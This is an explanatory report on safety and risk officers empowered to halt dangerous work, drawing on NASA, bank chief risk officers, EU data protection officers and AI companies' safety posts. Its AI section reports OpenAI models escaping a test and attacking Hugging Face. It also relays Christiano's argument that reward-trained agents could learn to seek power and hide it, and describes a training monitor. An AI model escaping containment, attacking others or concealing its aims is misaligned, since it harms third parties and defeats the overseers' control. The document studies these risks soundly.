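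The panel could delay funding, but it eventually cleared every proposal. That is a lenient record, though changing a project is often better than cancelling it. It helped that applicants wrote their statements before the research began, whereas AI researchers at NeurIPS had to add impact statements to finished papers. But a survey can't show that the changes made anything safer, and people who have just received a grant may view the process favourably. Scientists who refused to take part could also look for funding elsewhere, and a team with a worrying experiment might find it easily if a company wanted the result.

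### Protected officers who can't stop anything

European law gives data protection officers much stronger protection than American law gives the other officers, but it does not give them a veto. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires public bodies and many companies that handle sensitive personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law, and deals with the regulator.

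The employer can't tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. In 2022 the EU's highest court let Germany go further and allow dismissal only for a serious reason, provided this did not force employers to keep an officer who could no longer do the job properly.

The officer's other duties mustn't create a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit, and so would have had to check some of their own decisions. An organisation that saved money by making its chief risk officer responsible for extinction risk could have the same problem.

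A hospital can feed patients' records into a new system even if its data protection officer objects, though European regulators recommend that it write down its reasons for ignoring the advice. If an assessment shows a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, however, it must consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can ban the processing. The officer can therefore speak fairly freely, and the power to stop the work belongs to someone outside the hospital. This is close to the arrangement in which an extinction-risk officer would keep an outside board informed.

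### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

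NASA's booster managers challenged the data. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior manager told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call the night before the launch. The officials who made the final decision never heard that engineers on the call had objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that they normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night they had to prove that it wasn't.

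The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, thought the story of managers overruling engineers was too simple. Most of the managers involved were engineers themselves. They had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had gradually come to treat the damage as normal, and by their usual standards the evidence that cold affected the seals was thin. On this account, the authority to stop the launch would have helped only if the person who had it could act on weak evidence.

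The commission recommended a safety office whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one that year. The office did not prevent the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During launch that January, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried to get military images of the damage, but managers turned the requests down. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

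This time safety staff had attended the meetings, but the investigators described them as "present but passive". The central safety office could set policy, but many shuttle safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The investigators called for an independent technical authority to control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

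NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists in 2005. The next year it changed to a system run through its research and flight centres, in which engineering, safety and medical staff had their own budgets and reporting lines to the administrator. If a manager wants to accept a risk to people's safety, the relevant authority must agree that it is acceptable and a representative of the people in danger must consent. An organisation couldn't copy the consent requirement for extinction risk, because everyone alive would be in danger.

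The system faced a disagreement in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching *Discovery* because more foam might come off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not then try to block the launch, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew on 4 July and returned safely.

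NASA's two most senior safety and engineering officials could not stop a launch that their boss, Griffin, wanted. The process was still better than the one before *Challenger*, because Griffin had heard the objections and took responsibility in public, and the crew had a way to survive if he was wrong. These things would not help much if the damage were worldwide and irreversible.

The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights is (111/113)²², or about 68%, even if nothing had improved. A later decision is more encouraging. In August 2024 NASA had to choose whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had faulty thrusters. Boeing believed it was safe, but everyone NASA polled,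 including its safety and engineering authorities, recommended bringing it back empty. It landed without trouble, so perhaps the astronauts would have been fine, but NASA had accepted months of delay and embarrassment rather than risk their lives.

### Which posts had real power

| Post | Source of power | Reports to | Power to stop work | Protection from dismissal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
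| Radiation safety officer | NRC licence | Management | Can stop unsafe operations | General rule against retaliation | Fines for neglecting the post; no count of stops |
| Biosafety officer | NIH funding terms | Committee and university | None listed; committee can refuse approval | None in the guidelines | Little evidence on how well committees work |
| Institutional contact | Federal funding terms | Not specified | Can refuse to certify an application | None in the policy | Too new to judge |
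| Planetary protection officer | NASA rules, based on a treaty | NASA's safety office | Certifies missions; NASA's leaders decide | Ordinary federal employment rules | Learned late about Curiosity's drill |
| Stanford panel | University grant terms | AI institute | Can hold up a grant | Not specified | Cleared 41 of 41, some after changes |
| Data protection officer | EU law | Highest management | None | Strong | Regulator can ban the work |
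| NASA's technical authorities | NASA rules | Own route to administrator | Can object; administrator decides | Ordinary federal employment rules | Overruled in 2006, followed in 2024 |

The radiation safety officer can stop work but has no special protection against dismissal, while the data protection officer is the hardest to dismiss but can't stop anything. An organisation that wants an officer to have both the power to stop work and protection against dismissal would need to write its own rules.

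The power to stop work mostly depended on a permission that somebody outside the project could refuse or withdraw, such as the NRC's licence, a grant or a biosafety committee's approval. Scientists who need permission to start have to show that the work is safe, but if work goes ahead unless somebody objects, the objector has to prove that it is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to. This difference matters even more for an unlikely catastrophe, because a critic can almost never prove that it would happen.

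Officers also had only as much power as the person who granted it allowed. NASA's administrator could overrule the agency's safety chief, and a university president could presumably overrule a campus safety officer. An officer whose powers come from a licence is in a stronger position, because the employer can't cancel those powers without putting the licence at risk. Separate funding seems to help too, though the main evidence for that is the *Columbia* accident, which had several other causes.

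These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, many of which are famous because something went wrong. Newspapers would rarely report that an officer had stopped a bad experiment. Economists have compared bank risk officers across many firms, but nobody appears to have done the same for officers who can halt research.

None of these officers has had to stop an experiment that might have caused human extinction. Radiation officers usually halt work just until a problem is fixed. An extinction-risk officer might have to stop a project for years, or permanently, because of a danger that nobody could measure and most of the team didn't believe in. A director who would accept a week's delay to repair a cracked shield might fight that decision hard.

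## Whether appointing a chief risk officer makes banks safer

Enough banks have appointed chief risk officers for researchers to compare the results. The officer's staff typically estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, propose limits, and tell the chief executive and the board when somebody exceeds them. If traders want to double their holding of mortgage bonds, the officer can object, but whether anyone has to listen varies by bank. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banking, describes some who wanted to be influential advisers on big decisions and others who wanted the bank to use risk measures to help judge performance.

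Chief risk officers were common at US banks long before they were required. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and a 2014 rule under it required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. The officer needed experience in assessing a bank's risks and had to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets needed only the committee. In 2018 Congress raised the size thresholds, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now applies most of its stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion.

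### Three studies that disagree

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that banks with stronger risk management were safer. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed chief risk officers later used more of the new and risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a mortgage or an interest rate. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that forcing banks to appoint an officer made them safer.

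| Study | US banks | Years | What it compared | Measure of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 | 1995–2010 | Strong and weak risk management | Share-price falls on the worst days |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 | 1995–2010 | Banks with and without the post | Use of new derivatives |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 | 2005–2015 | Banks that had to create the post and banks that already had it | Daily swings in share price |

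Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank;
- whether that person was among its five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

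They combined the six into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the single score that best captures how the six vary together. They then compared each bank's index with its tail risk the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. For the average bank, this fall was 4.7%.

When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks), its tail risk was 13.2% lower the next year. For an average bank, that would cut a 4.7% fall on a bad day to about 4.1%. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis.

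It is less clear that the officer was the cause. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, the lower tail risk and the healthier loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a significant effect on its own. Some of the pay figures are also estimates, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

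### Why an officer might make things worse

The derivatives study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by the software company Ncontracts. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations for their findings. The first is that the new officers wanted to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, rather than minimise risk. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says the officers "rebranded themselves" and began to treat the bank's safety margin as money that should be earning a return for shareholders. Derivatives helped them take the bank up to its permitted limits.

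The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something virtuous to feel free to be less careful afterwards. Managers may have relaxed because the bank had hired somebody to watch the risks. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that the bank has named the person who is supposed to act. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the result to appointing a pyromaniac as fire warden. That comparison fits the first explanation much better than the second, in which the risk officer may be competent but other managers become less careful.

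The second explanation is hard to confirm because data on what banks held can't show what their traders were thinking. More derivatives also don't always mean more danger, since banks use them to protect themselves against losses too. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives business had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with bigger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management.

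### What happened when the law required it

The Dodd-Frank rules offered a way round this problem, because they made some banks create a post they had not chosen to create. Balasubramanyan and colleagues calculated

effect = (change in risk at banks that had to appoint an officer) − (change in risk at banks that already had one).

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer market, cancels out. For the board committees, the effect was close to zero. For the officers, daily swings in share price rose, relative to the other group, by 23% of the median bank's swings, which would mean that the requirement made banks riskier.

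But only four banks had to appoint an officer, compared with 19 that already had one. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had officers, so it had further to fall afterwards, and that alone would make the formula's result positive. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. The study is therefore poor evidence that compulsory officers do harm, though four banks are also too few to rule out a benefit.

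The researchers suggest that some banks may have appointed officers without giving them any power. Between 2005 and 2015, the average bank went from using the word "risk" 170 times in its company filings to using it 322 times, but it is much easier for a bank to write about risk than to reduce its lending.

No comparison of many banks published since 2019 seems to have settled the disagreement.

### A post without standing

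All three results could be right, because a bank can appoint a chief risk officer without giving the post much standing, and a study that only counts posts will include many weak ones. In the sample Ellul and Yerramilli used, banks had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, about 81% of the time. They had one who was an executive officer about 40% of the time, and one who was among the five best paid about 21% of the time. So about half the officers lacked executive rank, and only about one in four was among the five best paid.

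Other studies had similar results. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. An earlier study of mortgage lenders, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

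However, banks choose how much standing to give a risk officer, so researchers can overestimate or underestimate the officer's effect. A cautious bank may lend carefully and also pay its risk officer well, so the officer looks effective even if the bank would have been just as safe without one. A bank that expects trouble may hire a strong officer, who then seems to have caused it.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both patterns in how banks behaved after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks hired strong officers in response to danger, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk management most. They didn't, and their risk management stayed weaker than other banks' for years. This suggests careful banks tend to stay careful, which would make their officers look more effective than they are.

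To get round this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted the later strength of each bank's risk management from the improvements that other banks of similar size made between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own appetite for risk should have little influence on what its competitors did. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. That is encouraging, though banks of the same size may also have had similar customers and business plans. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that banks' changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

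### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups in California, had no working chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, and many people connected the failure to the lack of a risk officer.

ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that the officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April 2022 and took a non-executive role that included helping to find a successor. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Izurieta left in October and that Kim Olson took over in December. It adds that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the Federal Reserve was examining the vacancy. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the OIG, says SVB's managers had removed the officer over concerns about the officer's experience and qualifications.

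SVB's main problem was its bonds. Its deposits grew quickly when interest rates were low, and it put much of the money into bonds that would take years to mature. Such bonds lose value when rates rise, as they did throughout 2022. By the end of that year, SVB had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on bonds it had meant to hold to maturity, and its capital was only $15.5 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became nervous. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that.

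SVB had a chief risk officer while it was buying most of these bonds. It had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded by changing their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Later that year they removed the bank's remaining protection against rising rates. An officer in the post that summer could have objected, but might well have been overruled.

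The best evidence on the officer's influence is a letter that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's bank regulator sent to SVB's board on 31 May. Their examination had begun in March, when Izurieta was still in the post. The regulators found that the risk team "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature". Directors on the risk committee had never met the chief risk officer in private, and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the officer's performance. Management's risk committees could only advise. Internal auditors hadn't planned any checks on the risk team in 2020 or 2021.

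The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of SVB's failure lists four causes: the bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks, supervisors didn't fully appreciate its weaknesses as it grew, they were too slow to make it fix the ones they found, and policy changes had weakened the rules and made supervisors less assertive. Neither the summary nor the review's chapter on supervision mentions that the chief risk officer post was vacant. They do criticise the system around the post, including executives' pay, which depended on short-term profits and took no account of risk.

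According to the summary, it is hard to work out from one failure how much each cause mattered. The vacancy in the chief risk officer post may have made things worse, but it looks more like a sign of how little influence the post had. In January, nine weeks before the bank failed, SVB (2023) announced that Olson would lead the risk team and build "a culture of risk management across the company".

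### Making named managers liable

The United Kingdom tries to make senior bankers careful by holding them personally responsible. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, regulators must approve each senior manager, including the chief risk officer, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

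This arrangement might reduce moral licensing, because the head of trading remains personally liable for trading even if the bank has an excellent risk officer.

The regulators can fine executives even when their bank hasn't collapsed. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer changeover that locked customers out of their accounts.

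The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But these banks were telling their own supervisor what they thought of its rules, and the survey can't show whether they took less risk. Firms have also complained about the paperwork, and in July 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the burden.

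### What carries over to research

Researchers have had daily share prices, thousands of bad loans and two financial crises to study, and they still disagree about whether chief risk officers make banks safer. Nobody could run a similar study of whether such officers reduce extinction risk. If 1,000 laboratories each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing human extinction, the first disaster would take about 1,000 years on average, and nobody would be left to compare the laboratories that had risk officers with those that didn't.

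Banks also have supervisors who can compare them with each other. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Even so, the supervisors acted too late. A university's board would have no comparable figure to show whether its extinction-risk officer was doing badly.

The lessons about standing should still apply, because they concern how people treat a colleague who brings bad news. A research organisation could avoid SVB's arrangement by having its board meet the officer in private and judge the officer's performance itself. At least one board member would need to know enough science to follow the argument. Following the example of the British rules, the organisation could also keep the lead scientist personally responsible for the experiment, so that appointing an officer doesn't give the scientist an excuse to be less careful.

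An organisation should also be careful about how it uses numerical limits. If it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, scientists and the officer might design experiments so that the estimated risk falls just below that figure, as the bank officers did with their safety margins. A bank can at least measure many of its risks fairly well, but a scientist whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten could be far over the limit without knowing it.

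Mikes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, found that some corporate risk teams focus on measuring risk, while others distrust the numbers and give top managers expert opinions and scenarios. An extinction-risk officer would usually have to work in the second way. The officer's standing would then matter even more, because a director can dismiss an opinion more easily than a measured loss.

Biology is probably the best field for collecting better evidence. Laboratories have enough spills, infections and near misses that, if they report these honestly, researchers could compare laboratories whose safety officers have real standing with laboratories whose officers don't. Fewer accidents in the first group would be relevant to the risk of a dangerous microbe escaping, though they would not prove that an officer could prevent human extinction. Physicists have no such record for a new kind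 of collider.

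## What happened to these jobs at AI companies

AI companies have gone further than other research organisations in giving specific people responsibility for catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an officer who must approve decisions about its models. OpenAI has had heads of preparedness, heads of safety and a board committee that can hold back a release. Both companies compete hard to build better models, so their record is a fair test of whether such posts last when caution could put a company behind its competitors. Published policies describe what the officers are supposed to do. Information about who held the posts and why they left comes mostly from press reports and people's own announcements, which are less complete.

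### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Dario Amodei and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they worried that it was putting commercial success before safety (Fortune, 2025). Amodei founded Anthropic the next year. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers the most severe harms from AI, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying it out, therefore has a job close to that of an extinction-risk officer. The officer has six listed duties:

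- propose changes to the policy when it needs them;
- approve relevant decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- check that major contracts fit the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receive and deal with reports that somebody may have broken it;
- decide what it means in unclear cases.

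Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Specialists draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

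The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only in special cases, such as when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Anthropic applies the term to models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

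The written policy lets the officer refuse to approve a model, but it doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive disagrees, whom the officer reports to, or who can dismiss the officer.

The first known holder of the post was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current policy does not name the officer, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan.

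Colleagues can't easily ignore or dismiss a co-founder, so a co-founder has the standing that Silicon Valley Bank's risk officer lacked. But both men also held senior technical jobs at the company whose models they had to judge, and as founders they stood to gain if it grew. European regulators would not let a data protection officer combine two such roles.

Under the policy, staff can report a possible breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones.

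### Has the officer ever changed a decision?

There appears to be no public record of the officer stopping something the rest of Anthropic's management wanted. The closest possible example is from May 2025, when the company put stronger protections on its model Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the policy required them. The chief executive, Amodei, made such decisions together with the officer, and Anthropic hasn't said whether either had to persuade the other. In November 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it was Amodei who announced the delay.

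The public record is better on small failures. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have understated what it could do. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to give the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous. It began tracking the gaps in its testing and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

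Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But unlike a hospital with a radiation licence, a company that writes the rule and judges its own compliance can fix a breach by relaxing the rule.

The officer also depends on the quality of the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluator METR, explains why. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They presumably knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to use and sell it.

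Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the report's assessment of misaligned AI. The review may find mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is the AI being assessed.

### When the promise became expensive

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now says it can't be the only company to follow its recommendations for the industry, because if one careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

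In the new version, Anthropic makes a narrower promise. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match them. It can also pause at any other time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summarised the change as Anthropic giving up its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the old policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

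Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might hand the lead to a more careless one. But any rival could make the same argument, and if they all do, no company will pause. The officer's approval also provides less protection after the rewrite, because an officer who wants to refuse a model has a weaker rule to cite. Under the current policy, the officer and the chief executive propose changes and the board approves them, so the person who enforces the rules also helps to loosen them.

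Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the company's trust. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts self-improving AI at the core of its business plan in the filing, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

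The following month, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement attacking Anthropic's reputation for safety. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's complaint that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". An officer whose job is to apply the company's policy has no obvious way to object to its business plan.

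### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. Staff turnover there has been much faster than at Anthropic.

| Post | Holder | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to spring 2025 | Stepped down |
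| | Nobody | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI advertised the job in December |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | Unclear after July 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until November 2024 | Left the company |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left the company |
| | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | Began as interim head |

Madry's new job still included some safety work, according to Fortune. In April 2025, Obsolete's article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* revealed that his successor had stepped down. OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework shortly after Obsolete asked for comment. The article also lists earlier losses. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was trying to make smarter-than-human AI safe. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic,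 and Weng also left.

The post of head of preparedness then stayed empty for about ten months, longer than the gap at Silicon Valley Bank. The work continued because OpenAI had a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, to review its models. But a committee that meets about particular models isn't the same as a person responsible for the whole subject every day.

OpenAI tried hard to fill the post. It offered $550,000 a year plus shares, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time to deal with them.

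### The changes of summer 2026

Five months later OpenAI reorganised. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), citing Wired, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021 and had run its tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

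In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

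As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now look after separate risks such as biology and cyberattacks. The two accounts differ on whether what remains is still a team. For an outsider, it matters more whether one person still considers all the risks together, and OpenAI says Jain does. That is a reasonable answer, but Jain also runs the rest of safety, whereas the head of preparedness worked mainly on catastrophic risk.

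That summer, OpenAI also took precautions that delayed its training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

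The company also made new monitoring compulsory when training its more capable models by trial and error. The system checks every token (a fragment of text) that a model handles and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing required. The model that escaped had no such monitoring because, according to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

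In November OpenAI said it would require a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. People who want to proceed will have to make their case first, as researchers do when they seek a biosafety committee's approval.

OpenAI changed who was responsible for catastrophic risk several times, yet it still paused work when its own tests alarmed it. That counts against the idea that a pause requires a stable post. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI doesn't need such a post, since its models had already attacked another company before the pause.

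### A board committee that can block a release

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It had the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the company.

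Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports from OpenAI's leaders and review their decisions, which the board can reverse. That is more formal power than any safety officer at OpenAI has had. But Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Paul Christiano joined the board and the committee in September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI years earlier and later led safety work at a US government institute. In Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he explained that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly, in the very near term. His argument runs roughly as follows:

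1. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might happen within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones. Within six months of full automation, there could be more progress in algorithms than in nearly the whole past decade.
3. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing, and recent incidents suggest that the danger is more than theoretical.
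4. If companies build superintelligent AI without better ways of aligning it, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

Christiano put the risk of loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong by then. He says the numbers state his own beliefs, and they are open to all the objections to such forecasts. Even so, it is extraordinary for a director to publish them. His one-year figure is more than 10,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb, though loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone.

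He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought the company could reduce the risk significantly if it responded well, and he wanted to offer the committee his expertise. He was encouraged that its other members took the problem seriously. He stressed that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

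A board that appoints someone with these views has at least not chosen a yes-man. But Christiano's own test is difficult to apply to a committee that keeps its decisions secret.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind relies mostly on internal councils. In 2025 it described one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and another that reviews projects for responsibility and safety. Its frontier safety framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and doesn't identify who would stop a dangerous model.

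Meta's framework involves a leadership team and experts from several disciplines in these decisions. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitment might not apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, weakened its written commitments within months. In its February 2025 framework, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it says only that it "may" give qualified outsiders or government agencies fuller copies of its publications. It does promise to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat.

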